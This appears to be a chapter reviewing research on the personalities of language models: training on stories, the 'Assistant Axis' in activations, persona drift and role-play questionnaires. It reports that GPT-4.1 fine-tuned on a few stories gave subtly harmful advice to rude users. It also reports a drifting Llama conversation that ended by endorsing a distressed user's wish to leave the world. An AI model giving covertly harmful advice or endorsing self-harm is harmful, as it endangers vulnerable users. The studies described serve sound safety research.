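The speaker equation at the start of this section raises the question of whether the habits of human characters in an assistant's training data can affect its own, even though the assistant is not supposed to be any of them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning two finished assistants, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, on short stories that contained no AI.

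In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the person asking for help became insulting and the helper responded with subtly harmful advice. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. After training on 6,000 stories without such harmful advice, the rate with a rude user was 0.9%.

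A second experiment, with Kimi-K2.6, is more relevant to personality. The helpers in these stories always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hinted that they disliked the work. In one story, for example, a helper's fingers paused over the keyboard at the mention of a spreadsheet task. The researchers removed any story that stated the preference openly. After training, the assistant was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task when offered an alternative, so it had picked up an attitude that the stories only implied.

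When models were fine-tuned on stories in which helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant more often adopted the helpful characters' habit. A system prompt that made the assistant unhelpful reversed this. The effect also appeared in base models fine-tuned on the stories, so it doesn't depend on post-training.

These experiments isolate the effect of the stories, because the comparison models trained on similar stories without the trait. But the training was short and concentrated and came after the assistant was finished, whereas pretraining mixes such characters with a vast amount of other text. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues added fiction with admirable AI characters to the last part of pretraining. This fiction reduced misaligned choices much less than documents about the specific situations in the test did.

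If the same effect occurs in pretraining, calm professionals in the pretraining data would shape the assistant more than anxious diarists, even if the diarists wrote more of the text. The spreadsheet method could test part of this. Researchers would keep a helper's advice the same but describe the helper as either relaxed or worried, train the assistant on each version, and then measure its neuroticism with a balanced scale.

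## The default persona in a model's internal activity

Questionnaires and multiple-choice tests depend on a model's answers. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it writes, which don't depend on how it describes itself. This requires access to the model's internals, so most of the work covers models that anyone can download.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a particular weighted combination of the numbers. If the points tend to lie further along some direction when a model writes politely than when it writes rudely, position along that direction can serve as a measure of politeness.

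Calculating a position along a direction takes only multiplication and addition. If each token had two numbers, the point (3, 4) would be at position 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

### Mapping 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used activations to find where the default persona lies among the other characters a model can play. They studied three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their method had five steps:

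1. They drew up a list of 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five system prompts for each. The roles ranged from consultant and gamer to oracle and ghost.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 5 × 240 = 1,200 responses per role. One question asked for its view of people who take credit for others' work.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each response was fully in role, partly in role (still identifying as an AI) or not in role. The researchers dropped the last group.
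4. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in a role's remaining responses. The result is a role vector. Full and partial role-play counted separately, so some roles had two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total.
5. For the default persona, they averaged the activations from another 1,200 responses to the same questions, given with a neutral system prompt or none.

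They then applied principal component analysis to the role vectors. This method treats each vector as a point and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, called the first component. The second component is the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If a few components cover most of the spread, the roles differ mainly in a few ways. It took 4 components to cover 70% of the spread in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

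The researchers interpreted each component by looking at the roles at either end. The first ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The arrangement of roles along it was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components were less consistent. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, while in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

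### Where the default persona lies

The default persona was 0.03 from the consultant end of the first component, on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end, where 0.50 is the middle. Lu and colleagues illustrate this result with Llama 3.3 70B.

The default responses were not used to find the components, so the analysis did not force them to an extreme, but the components do depend on the choice of role vectors. Each role could supply at most one vector from full role-play, so at least 100 of the vectors for each model must have come from responses in which the model still identified as an AI. The first component may therefore partly measure how fully a model is in role, as well as what kind of character it is playing. A list of roles without ghosts and bards might also have produced a different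 first component.

There was an exception too. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not single out the default persona. For this reason, Lu and colleagues recommend calculating the direction by subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average default activation − average of the fully role-played vectors

In the three main models, this axis and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. The existence of an axis is weak evidence, though, because subtracting one average from another always produces some direction. Moving a model along the axis and observing the effect gives better evidence.

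The direction with the most spread also need not represent a personality trait. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 406 fictional characters and looked for the directions that best predicted the characters' Big Five scores. In activations at the end of the prompt, the directions with the most spread were almost at right angles to the predictive ones. They used different data and an earlier layer, so their result doesn't contradict the Assistant Axis, but it is a reason not to read the axis as a measure of calmness or agreeableness.

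The closest thing to a replication is in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026). Using only 30 roles and 50 questions, they obtained an English axis for Qwen 3 32B with a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one. The measurement is therefore repeatable in that model and doesn't depend on the full list of roles.

The axis is less stable across languages. Its English version was compared with versions calculated in 30 other languages, and the similarity ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the low figure. In languages with less text on the web, the default persona also tended to lie further from the Assistant end of the English axis. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and nobody checked the translations,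 so translation errors could account for some of the differences.

These results don't fully match those from the questionnaires. Qwen's default persona was closer to the Assistant end in Chinese than in any other non-English language, but the models Shao and colleagues tested tended to score lower on emotional stability and agreeableness in Chinese than in English.

### The nearest traits

Lu and colleagues also calculated vectors for 240 traits. For each trait, they subtracted the average activations under prompts that discouraged it from the average under prompts that encouraged it. The table shows the five trait vectors most similar to each model's default activations and the five least similar.

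| Model | Most similar | Least similar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

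Gemma's list fits the calm and conscientious parts of the usual questionnaire profile, and Llama's suggests high agreeableness. Qwen's five words read like a description of a careful teacher, and none clearly refers to low neuroticism.

Part of this match is only in the wording. The "calm" vector comes from prompts about how to answer, so it captures a manner of writing, while a neuroticism scale measures how often someone worries or feels low. The traits least similar to the default persona describe someone flippant, petty or theatrical. If the persona were mainly the opposite of a neurotic one, words like "anxious" or "gloomy" should appear among them instead. The lists also rank traits without comparing them to a human norm, so they can't show that a model is calmer than the average person.

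For openness, the internal activity matches the questionnaire results less well. Most chatbots score high on openness in self-report questionnaires, but Gemma's default is far from "poetic", and in both Gemma and Qwen "bohemian" is at the opposite end of the first component from the default. Openness also includes curiosity, which may be why a sober assistant can still score high on it.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, estimated Big Five scores from activations directly. For each trait, they prompted a model to show it strongly and then to avoid it, and GPT-4.1-mini scored both sets of responses from 0 to 100. They drew a line between the two average activations and found how far along it the model's activations lay under a neutral prompt. If c is that fraction, the estimated score is

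score = s_low + c × (s_high − s_low)

For example, if the responses avoiding neuroticism scored 5, those showing it scored 95, and the neutral activations lay 30% of the way along the line, the estimate would be 5 + 0.3 × 90 = 32.

The table shows the estimates for two of their models, with scores from the 120-statement IPIP questionnaire on the same 0–100 scale.

| Trait | Qwen 2.5 7B, activations | Qwen 2.5 7B, questionnaire | Llama 3 8B, activations | Llama 3 8B, questionnaire |
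|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 83.6 | 87.5 | 94.1 | 86.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 87.6 | 72.9 | 86.6 | 77.7 |
| Extraversion | 42.9 | 66.7 | 51.0 | 74.0 |
| Agreeableness | 93.4 | 88.5 | 95.8 | 85.4 |
| Neuroticism | 36.5 | 38.5 | 32.1 | 30.6 |

This is the closest match between activations and the questionnaire profile. In both models, neuroticism is lowest and agreeableness is highest. The activation scores also changed much less when the researchers reworded their prompts.

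The exact values are less reliable. The ends of each scale come from an AI judge, and the method assumes that a trait rises evenly along a straight line. If that were true, the estimate should be close to the score the judge gives a model's ordinary free-form answers. For Llama's neuroticism, the estimate was 32, but the judge scored those answers at 12.

A more direct test of calmness would look for activity linked to worry. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers could measure how active the representations of fear or sadness are by default, and whether they become more active when the model plays an anxious character.

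### What was there before post-training

Gemma 2 27B is available in both base and post-trained versions, so Lu and colleagues could check whether the range of characters came from pretraining. The first three components in the two versions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The default responses also lay at one end of the first component in the base model.

The obvious interpretation is that pretraining supplies the range of characters and post-training selects a place within it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into a general account of AI assistants. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In a summary of the theory, Anthropic is less confident that it is complete, since post-training might also give a model goals of its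 own, and questions whether it will hold for models with longer and more intensive post-training.

The Gemma comparison supports only part of this account. It used the base model's activations as it read responses that were all written by the tuned model. The high similarities show that both versions represent the same text in nearly the same way, so the distinctions between characters were already present in the base model. They don't show which character the base model would adopt if it were writing, or how often.

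In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions, which means they added a multiple of it to the models' activations during text generation. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the Assistant end, they described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Agreeable traits also appeared more often in both models' completions.

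Mentions of neuroticism fell in Gemma, but the definition of neuroticism differed from a Big Five questionnaire's. The judge's list of neurotic words included "stubborn", "lazy" and "selfish" as well as "anxious", while "calm" and "relaxed" counted as introversion. A shift from selfish characters to kind ones could therefore register as a fall in neuroticism. In Llama, openness fell instead.

So the direction was already associated with helpful human professionals in the base models. This fits the experiments on training data, in which assistants picked up the habits of helpful characters in stories. The association doesn't show that those professionals are calmer than the other characters in the pretraining text.

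### Conversations that move a model away

The default persona can shift during a conversation. To track its position, Lu and colleagues had three other models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2) play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations each on coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, and gave the tested models no system prompt.

The models stayed near the Assistant end in coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations, although Gemma moved away when users asked for a particular creative voice. All three models moved much further away from it in conversations about emotional problems or their own nature. Llama moved furthest when the subject was AI's inner experience.

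Much of this movement, which the researchers call "persona drift", seems to be a response to the latest message rather than a gradual loosening. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply lay on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Replies to requests for checklists and technical explanations tended to lie near the default, while replies to personal disclosures and demands to describe inner experience tended to lie far from it.

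Some movement along the axis is expected, because a reply to someone in distress should not read like a reply about software. But position on the axis can also affect behaviour. In one simulated conversation, Llama moved steadily away from the default and ended by endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same messages while keeping the activations from falling below a set point on the axis, Llama recognised the distress and suggested seeking support from other people.

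Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found something similar in two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of separate features, many with a recognisable meaning. Some features were normally active when a model was playing a character or writing a story. Strong emotion from a user sometimes activated them in the default assistant as well, and its replies became theatrical. This happened immediately in Gemma and over several turns in Llama.

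These findings don't show that a model becomes more neurotic as it moves away from its default persona. The axis runs from sober to theatrical, and a theatrical character can be cheerful. Giving the models a balanced neuroticism scale at several points in such a conversation would show whether their calm profile changes too.

### Readiness to take on a role

Steering also affects how fully a model adopts a character. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the default, such as lawyer and debugger. The models usually still identified as an AI while playing these roles. The researchers then steered the models away from the Assistant end and asked them questions like "Who are you?"

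Steering made all three models more likely to drop the AI identity. Assigned the role of a debugger, Qwen called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience. Gemma usually took on non-human identities, while Llama took on human and non-human ones equally often. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, poetic voice that had little to do with the assigned role.

This is causal evidence that the axis affects whether a model answers as the Assistant or as someone else. But the questions were about identity, so the experiment can't show whether steering makes a model play an anxious character more convincingly.

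Some directions that researchers can measure reliably have less clear effects. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) calculated vectors for six occupational roles in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors were stable and easy to tell apart in both models. Adding them raised the share of answers fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen, but by no more than 7.0 in Llama.

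A model playing a character may still keep part of the Assistant. Danilov and colleagues compared the default assistant with four role-played personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in model-written stories. At the three layers they examined in Gemma, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the role-played personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the story characters. Some of this gap may arise because the story requests differed more from the assistant's prompts than the role-play requests did, although the researchers removed many features that depended on the wording.

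Default tendencies could carry over into role-play through these shared features. When the researchers strengthened one feature associated with the Assistant, the personas kept their own identities but repeatedly asked whether they could help.

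## Questionnaires answered in character

If a model's defaults carry over into the characters it plays, those characters should be calmer, kinder and more orderly than their descriptions suggest. Researchers test this by giving the model a persona and having it fill in a questionnaire as that person. The scores can be hard to interpret because some personas contain little information about the character, while others include an explicit instruction to be neurotic.

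### Short and full versions of the same person

Bai and colleagues tested their idea that detail in a persona compresses the baseline, using five personas that a language model had written. They used each persona in full and in a one-sentence version. The fourth was shortened to "You are a 23-year-old woman," and the fifth to a 21-year-old woman in the early stages of her career. They then had DeepSeek-V3 answer the 120-statement IPIP questionnaire 300 times for each version of each persona.

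The researchers tested whether a clustering program could separate two personas using only their scores. The program sorted the pooled runs of both personas into two groups without labels, and the researchers compared those groups with the true ones. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. For two groups of equal size, the index is roughly (2a − 1)², where a is the share of runs that the program sorts correctly.

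| Personas compared | Short versions | Full versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| All five together | 0.73 | 0.98 |

For the two young women, personas 4 and 5, the index rose from 0.08 to 0.92. By the formula above, the share of runs the program sorted correctly rose from about 64% to about 98%, compared with 50% for guessing. The short versions given to the model included almost nothing that distinguished the two women.

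The other pairs were easy to tell apart even in their short versions, so the model must have inferred different personalities from little more than age, sex and ethnicity. For the third persona, a 33-year-old Black woman in a service job, the model's reasoning was that such work takes empathy and reliability and that she would need some resilience. Her conscientiousness scores hardly varied between runs. When a description gives little detail, a model can therefore supply the rest from stereotypes as well as from its own defaults.

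The full descriptions may have improved the result for personas 4 and 5 by clustering each persona's scores more tightly, by moving the two women apart, or both. Bai and colleagues think it was mainly the tighter clustering, because the distance between the two cluster centres grew only from 2.00 to 2.57. But 2.00 is the distance between the groups that the program found, and with an index of 0.08 those groups had little to do with the personas. A program set to find two groups will split even a single cloud of points in half. If the researchers put the five traits on a common scale first, halving one cloud of this shape would leave centres about 1.95 apart, close to the reported 2.00.

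### What the stability coefficient measures

The researchers' other evidence for tighter scores is a coefficient of variation. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.34 for the short personas and from 0.22 to 0.25 for the full ones, and it fell for all five. They based it on the Mahalanobis distance of each run from the centre of its set:

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of trait scores from one run, μ is the average over all runs, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each trait varies and how the traits vary together. S makes a half-point gap count for less on a trait that varies a lot. The coefficient is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean.

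Bai and colleagues don't specify which runs they used to calculate S. If they calculated a separate S for each set of runs, the distances don't measure how spread out the scores are, because S rescales every set to the same spread. With five traits, the average of d² is then about 5 whether the scores are scattered or nearly identical.

Using one shared matrix would correct the distances but not the coefficient. Suppose three runs with a short persona lie 1, 2 and 3 units from their centre, and three runs with the full persona lie 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 units from theirs. The second set is ten times tighter, but the coefficient, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.41 for both. It depends on the shape of the distribution of scores, particularly on whether most runs lie at a similar distance from the centre. For any five-trait distribution that follows a bell curve, it would be about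 0.32, however widely the scores are spread.

The plain standard deviation of each trait would show whether detail makes the answers more stable. The researchers have released their code and data, so this should be easy to check. It wouldn't show whether detail weakens the baseline, because that depends on where the answers are centred. The researchers report that specific details in some personas moved neuroticism from extremely low to more moderate, but they give no figures.

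### Simulated populations and human age curves

Bai and colleagues' population experiments measure average trait scores. In people, these averages change with age in similar ways across countries, so the researchers compared the age curves of simulated people with human ones, using 600 personas in each of four conditions.

In the standard condition, a model expanded basic facts from a 1994 US census dataset, such as age, sex, education and occupation, into full profiles. The honesty condition used the same profiles but added an instruction not to appear perfect or overly positive when answering. In the narrative condition, the model had to write each profile as an accomplished novelist would, in at least 2,000 words. The last condition used fictional characters created by human authors, taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

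The table shows the distance between the simulated and human curves for each trait. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared distances.

| Trait | Standard | Honesty | Narrative | Fictional characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 32.23 | 26.50 | 9.98 | 4.85 |
| Extraversion | 21.05 | 24.39 | 30.80 | 13.77 |
| Openness | 28.74 | 30.80 | 11.92 | 11.07 |
| Agreeableness | 34.48 | 29.16 | 27.55 | 13.23 |
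| Conscientiousness | 37.92 | 30.50 | 25.95 | 7.28 |
| Total | 70.25 | 63.45 | 51.21 | 23.75 |

The total falls at every step, but the scores for individual traits don't always fall. Neuroticism improves the most in relative terms, by 85% (from 32.23 to 4.85), and conscientiousness improves by 81%. Extraversion gets worse under the honesty instruction and worse again under the narrative method, although the researchers write that the narrative method corrected it. Only the fictional characters bring it closer to the human curve than it was at the start.

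The total squared distance fell by about 1,403 between the honesty and narrative conditions. The squared distances for neuroticism and openness together fell by 1,409. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also improved, but extraversion worsened enough to cancel out their gains. Writing like a novelist made the simulated people about as anxious as real ones, but they were still much too agreeable and conscientious.

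The final figure of 23.75 is hard to judge because two samples of 600 real people would also differ somewhat, and Bai and colleagues don't report by how much. They also cite different sources for the human data in different parts of the paper.

### Double bias

In the first three conditions, a model wrote the personas and then answered for them, so its bias could enter twice. Bai and colleagues call this "double bias". The total error is a simple sum:

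simulated score − real score = (profile − real score) + (simulated score − profile)

"Profile" here means the score an independent reader would expect from a character's description. Suppose a group of real people averages 3.0 for neuroticism. The model invents characters whom readers would put at 2.5 on average, then answers for them and averages 2.2. Inventing the characters lowered the average by 0.5, and answering for them lowered it by another 0.3. Answers that matched the descriptions better could fix only the 0.3.

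The four conditions allow a rough comparison of the writing and answering stages. The honesty instruction, which affected only the answers, reduced the distance for neuroticism from 32 to 26.5. Changing how the model wrote the profiles brought it down to 10, so the writing stage seems to matter more for this trait.

The comparison is confounded, though, because the honesty instruction may have been too weak to remove all the bias in the answers, and the narrative prompt explicitly asked for characters with fears. A model that follows that request will write more anxious characters, whether or not its picture of ordinary people is more accurate. Having people rate the profiles before the model answered the questionnaires would have measured each stage separately.

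*The Personality Trap* comes closer to separating them, because its personas began with known scores. Five models received 826 completed copies of the short Eysenck questionnaire, wrote a persona to fit each one, and then took the same questionnaire as that persona. On a scale from 0 to 6, neuroticism averaged 3.08 in the original questionnaires and between 2.42 and 3.49 in the personas' answers, depending on the model. Only Llama 3.2 3B's personas scored clearly lower than the originals.

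This makes sense if the bias mostly fills gaps in the information the models are given. They had been given each person's answers to questions about nerves and worry, and the persona descriptions they wrote often echoed the questionnaire. One persona "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", which is almost the wording of an item. Some of the agreement between the two sets of scores therefore comes from copying. But the personas also took the BFI, whose items the descriptions hadn't copied, and its neuroticism scores correlated with the Eysenck scores at 0.91 to 0.93 in the three strongest models.

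The 826 original questionnaires were also simulated. GPT-4o filled them in as university students, most of them women of about 19. The simulated students averaged 5.89 out of 6 on the lie scale, which means they denied nearly every minor fault, such as cheating at a game or blaming someone else for their own mistake. The models that wrote the personas worked from these suspiciously faultless answers.

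### The claim of a scaling law

Bai and colleagues describe the fall from 70.25 to 23.75 as a scaling law, in which simulated personalities come closer to human ones as the personas become more detailed and realistic. They even say that such personas are all you need. In machine learning, a scaling law is usually a formula that researchers fit to many measurements and can use to predict how far a model's error will fall as some quantity grows, such as the amount of training data.

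This study tested one model under four conditions and did not measure detail, so its results can't be plotted against the level of detail. The researchers point out that text length is a poor measure of detail. Two of the four conditions also used the same profiles, so the change from 70.25 to 63.45 can't be an effect of more detail.

The last step, from 51.21 to 23.75, changed several things at once. The characters came from human authors instead of the model, which removed one half of the double bias. The model may also have known some of the characters from novels, summaries and essays in its training data. Wikidata mostly holds short facts, so a profile taken from it could be fairly thin, and the detail that mattered may have come from the training data instead of the prompt.

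The choice of fiction raises another problem, since stories tend to be about people in trouble. Suppose readers would give the characters an average of 3.6 for neuroticism, and the model makes every character 0.5 points calmer. The simulated average would be 3.1, so its distance from the human mean would be almost zero despite the model's bias.

Longer prompts don't always help, either. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) assigned traits as numbers, such as 80 out of 100 for extraversion. Their short prompt described only the five broad traits, while a longer one described each trait's narrower facets. In two of three models, the short prompt produced scores closer to the assigned values. The longer prompt added definitions of traits rather than facts about a person's life, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it does count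 against the idea that more text is better in itself.

A fairer test would start with real people who had already taken the questionnaire. Researchers could give several models longer and longer descriptions of each person and see how quickly the error fell and whether it fell for every trait. Using private individuals would keep the models from relying on prior knowledge. Because the true scores would be known, researchers could detect a bias toward calm answers even if the sample were unusually anxious.

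### Personas that name the trait

Telling a model outright to be neurotic or extraverted leaves much less to infer. If its scores still don't change, either it can't follow the instruction or its default is very strong.

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, concluded that most open models are "closed-minded", meaning they keep their own traits when told to adopt others. They tested 12 models available in early 2024, with 3.8 to 47 billion parameters. In one experiment, each model had to play all 16 of the four-letter personality types, using a description of each type's strengths, habits and relationships. The best model, SOLAR, matched the assigned type 79% of the time at a temperature near 0. Mistral, Vicuna and the smaller Llama 2 model did so 6% of the time, or one in 16, which is what a model would score if it gave the same type for every persona. The usual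 default was ENFJ.

The Big Five results are less discouraging. The prompt for each trait contained an instruction to show it strongly, a definition and examples of behaviour. Here are the changes in BFI scores for some of the models at a temperature near 0, as percentages of their default scores.

| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
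| Llama 3 8B | +11 | +7 | 0 | +233 | +43 |
| Phi-3 | +17 | +7 | +16 | +122 | +8 |
| Gemma 7B | +27 | +10 | +13 | +100 | +19 |
| SOLAR | +47 | +41 | +33 | +42 | +25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In most of the models, neuroticism rose more than any other trait, partly because it had the most room to rise. Llama 3 8B's neuroticism score went from 1.5 to 5.0, the top of the scale. Its conscientiousness score didn't change because it was already 5.0 with no persona. A small increase in agreeableness or conscientiousness is therefore poor evidence that a model fails to adopt an assigned personality. Asking for a rude or careless character would have been a better test, but La Cava and Tagarelli assigned only the high end of each trait.

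Scores for Mistral and its larger relative Mixtral changed by exactly zero on all five traits, even though two other models built on Mistral, NeuralChat and Dolphin, responded well. Perhaps the persona, which the software supplied as a system message, never reached Mistral and Mixtral in a form they could use, since even a model with a firmly fixed personality would normally change a few answers.

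La Cava and Tagarelli also tried adding an occupation to the prompt, using three that psychologists had chosen as suitable for each personality. This helped some models, mostly those that had already responded to the personality prompt. Mistral and Mixtral still responded to neither the personality nor the occupation.

Cho and Cheong found one model that clearly failed to become more neurotic in character. Alpaca 7B, released in 2023, scored 3.01 for neuroticism with no persona and 2.60 to 2.73, depending on the prompt, when instructed to show the trait as strongly as possible. Cho and Cheong suggest that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger.

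Their own results for newer models make this unlikely. They raised the assigned neuroticism value in steps from 0 to 90 and compared it with the questionnaire score. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.99 in Llama 3 8B, a Mistral model and Phi-4, which almost certainly had at least as much safety training as Alpaca. Alpaca may simply have been bad at following the instruction. However, a high correlation doesn't mean that the scores reached the right level, because a score that rose evenly from 2.0 to 2.5 would also correlate almost perfectly.

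The level of each trait matters when the aim is to imitate a particular person. Cho and Cheong gave the questionnaire to 17 graduate students and put each student's scores into a prompt. The models' typical error was about 1.8, compared with the 2.0 the researchers expected from random traits. It is evidently much easier for a model to shift a trait in the instructed direction than to match a real person's profile.

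### The traits that resist

Most of these experiments only raised traits, and many models already score fairly high on four of the Big Five by default. Asking for the unflattering end of every trait better shows which defaults are hard to override.

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) combined the high and low ends of the Big Five traits into 32 personas, such as an introverted, antagonistic, conscientious, neurotic and open person. They also assigned moods, occupations and political views. Five open models answered questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted in character. GPT-4o labelled the free text, and its labels agreed moderately well with human labels on a sample of 100.

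The models had trouble being consistently antagonistic, careless or neurotic, and some also struggled to be closed to new experience. Reusens and colleagues found that models could partly overcome their default profile when playing neurotic or sad characters, but were less consistent when playing antagonistic or careless ones. They attribute the difficulty to the same preference for desirable answers that Salecha and colleagues had found in questionnaires.

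When a persona didn't specify a trait, the models tended to make the character happy, agreeable, conscientious and open, unless a stereotype about that kind of person suggested otherwise. A sad character, for example, was also more introverted, less conscientious and less open than a happy one. Characters given an occupation were all extraverted except the economist.

Their results also suggest that questionnaires overstate how consistently a model stays in character. The models were most consistent in questionnaires, essays and social media posts. In ordinary chat, the researchers could not detect that traits the persona specified were any more consistent than those it left open. This is partly because a character has few chances to be antagonistic when asked, for example, about favourite music.

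*The Personality Trap* directly compares anxiety and antisocial behaviour. Its researchers took the same 826 questionnaires and changed the answers to give the highest possible score on either neuroticism or psychoticism. Psychoticism is Eysenck's term for aggressive, antisocial and rule-breaking tendencies, and has little to do with psychosis. The models again wrote personas and answered for them, so a perfectly faithful model would score the maximum of 6.

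| Model | Neuroticism when set to 6 | Psychoticism when set to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.00 | 5.51 |
| GPT-4o | 5.96 | 4.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.91 | 4.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.05 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.94 | 2.75 |

Three of the five models reproduced extreme neuroticism almost perfectly, so there is no sign that their calm default reduced it. All five softened psychoticism more than neuroticism. The two weaker models softened both traits, which could be due to a default or to information lost between the questionnaire and the persona.

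The psychoticism scale is also less reliable. It mixes questions about debt, drugs, marriage and following rules, and even people's answers to them don't correlate well. A model might describe a ruthless character convincingly and still fail to infer that character's views on marriage. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the scale, although other models also had trouble with antagonistic personas.

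Raising psychoticism also raised the share of non-binary personas, from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o. The researchers know of no evidence for such a link in people and warn that the models may be repeating a harmful stereotype. This is another way that the writing stage can distort a simulated population, and it wouldn't show up in a neuroticism score.

### Role and manner of speaking

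*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) varied a character's personality, role and way of speaking. GPT-5.2 was assigned either a high level of one Big Five trait or no trait. It played a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer, and spoke in an emotional, rational or unspecified style. The researchers generated 20 ten-turn dialogues for each of the 54 combinations, in both English and Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the character's traits from the dialogue rather than from questionnaire answers, so the scores describe how the character came across.

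The table shows roughly how much of the variation in each trait's English scores came from each factor. The rest came from combinations of factors and from chance.

| Trait | Assigned trait | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

The instruction to be neurotic had by far the strongest effect. In the chat role, every English dialogue with a neurotic character got the maximum score for neuroticism, whatever the style. These scores show no sign of a calm default. If anything, the model exaggerated the trait, since even a very anxious person can get through a short conversation without sounding anxious throughout.

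For conscientiousness and agreeableness, the style mattered much more than the assigned trait. A rational style made the character seem more conscientious, and an emotional style made it seem more agreeable. As in the study of open models, Nagao and colleagues assigned only high levels, so traits that are high by default had little room to rise. The small percentages for these two traits therefore don't show that the model would refuse to play a careless or disagreeable person.

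Style also changed the scores when no personality was assigned. An emotional style made the default character seem less stable in English and, to a smaller extent, in Japanese. So some of the calm a rater perceives is just a measured way of speaking, which a single instruction can remove.

### Models cast as therapy clients

In all these studies, researchers told the model to be neurotic or gave it a life that implied worry. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) instead told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that the model was a therapy client and the researcher was its therapist, then asked standard therapy questions about the past, relationships, work and the future. The prompt didn't ask the models to answer as anyone but themselves.

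All three models described their development as a source of distress, with pretraining as a chaotic childhood, fine-tuning as punishment and safety testing as betrayal. Gemini's account was the darkest and included strict parents and a fear of being wrong. No prompt had suggested any of this. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client, denied having feelings and redirected the concern to the user.

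The models also filled in clinical questionnaires, including the GAD-7, a seven-question measure of anxiety scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety. Khadangi and colleagues asked its questions one at a time in 100 sessions with four styles of therapist. Scores were in the moderate or severe range in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% of those with a cognitive therapist. They never reached that range with a neutral therapist or one who kept firm boundaries, so high scores depended on the therapist's manner and not only on the role of client.

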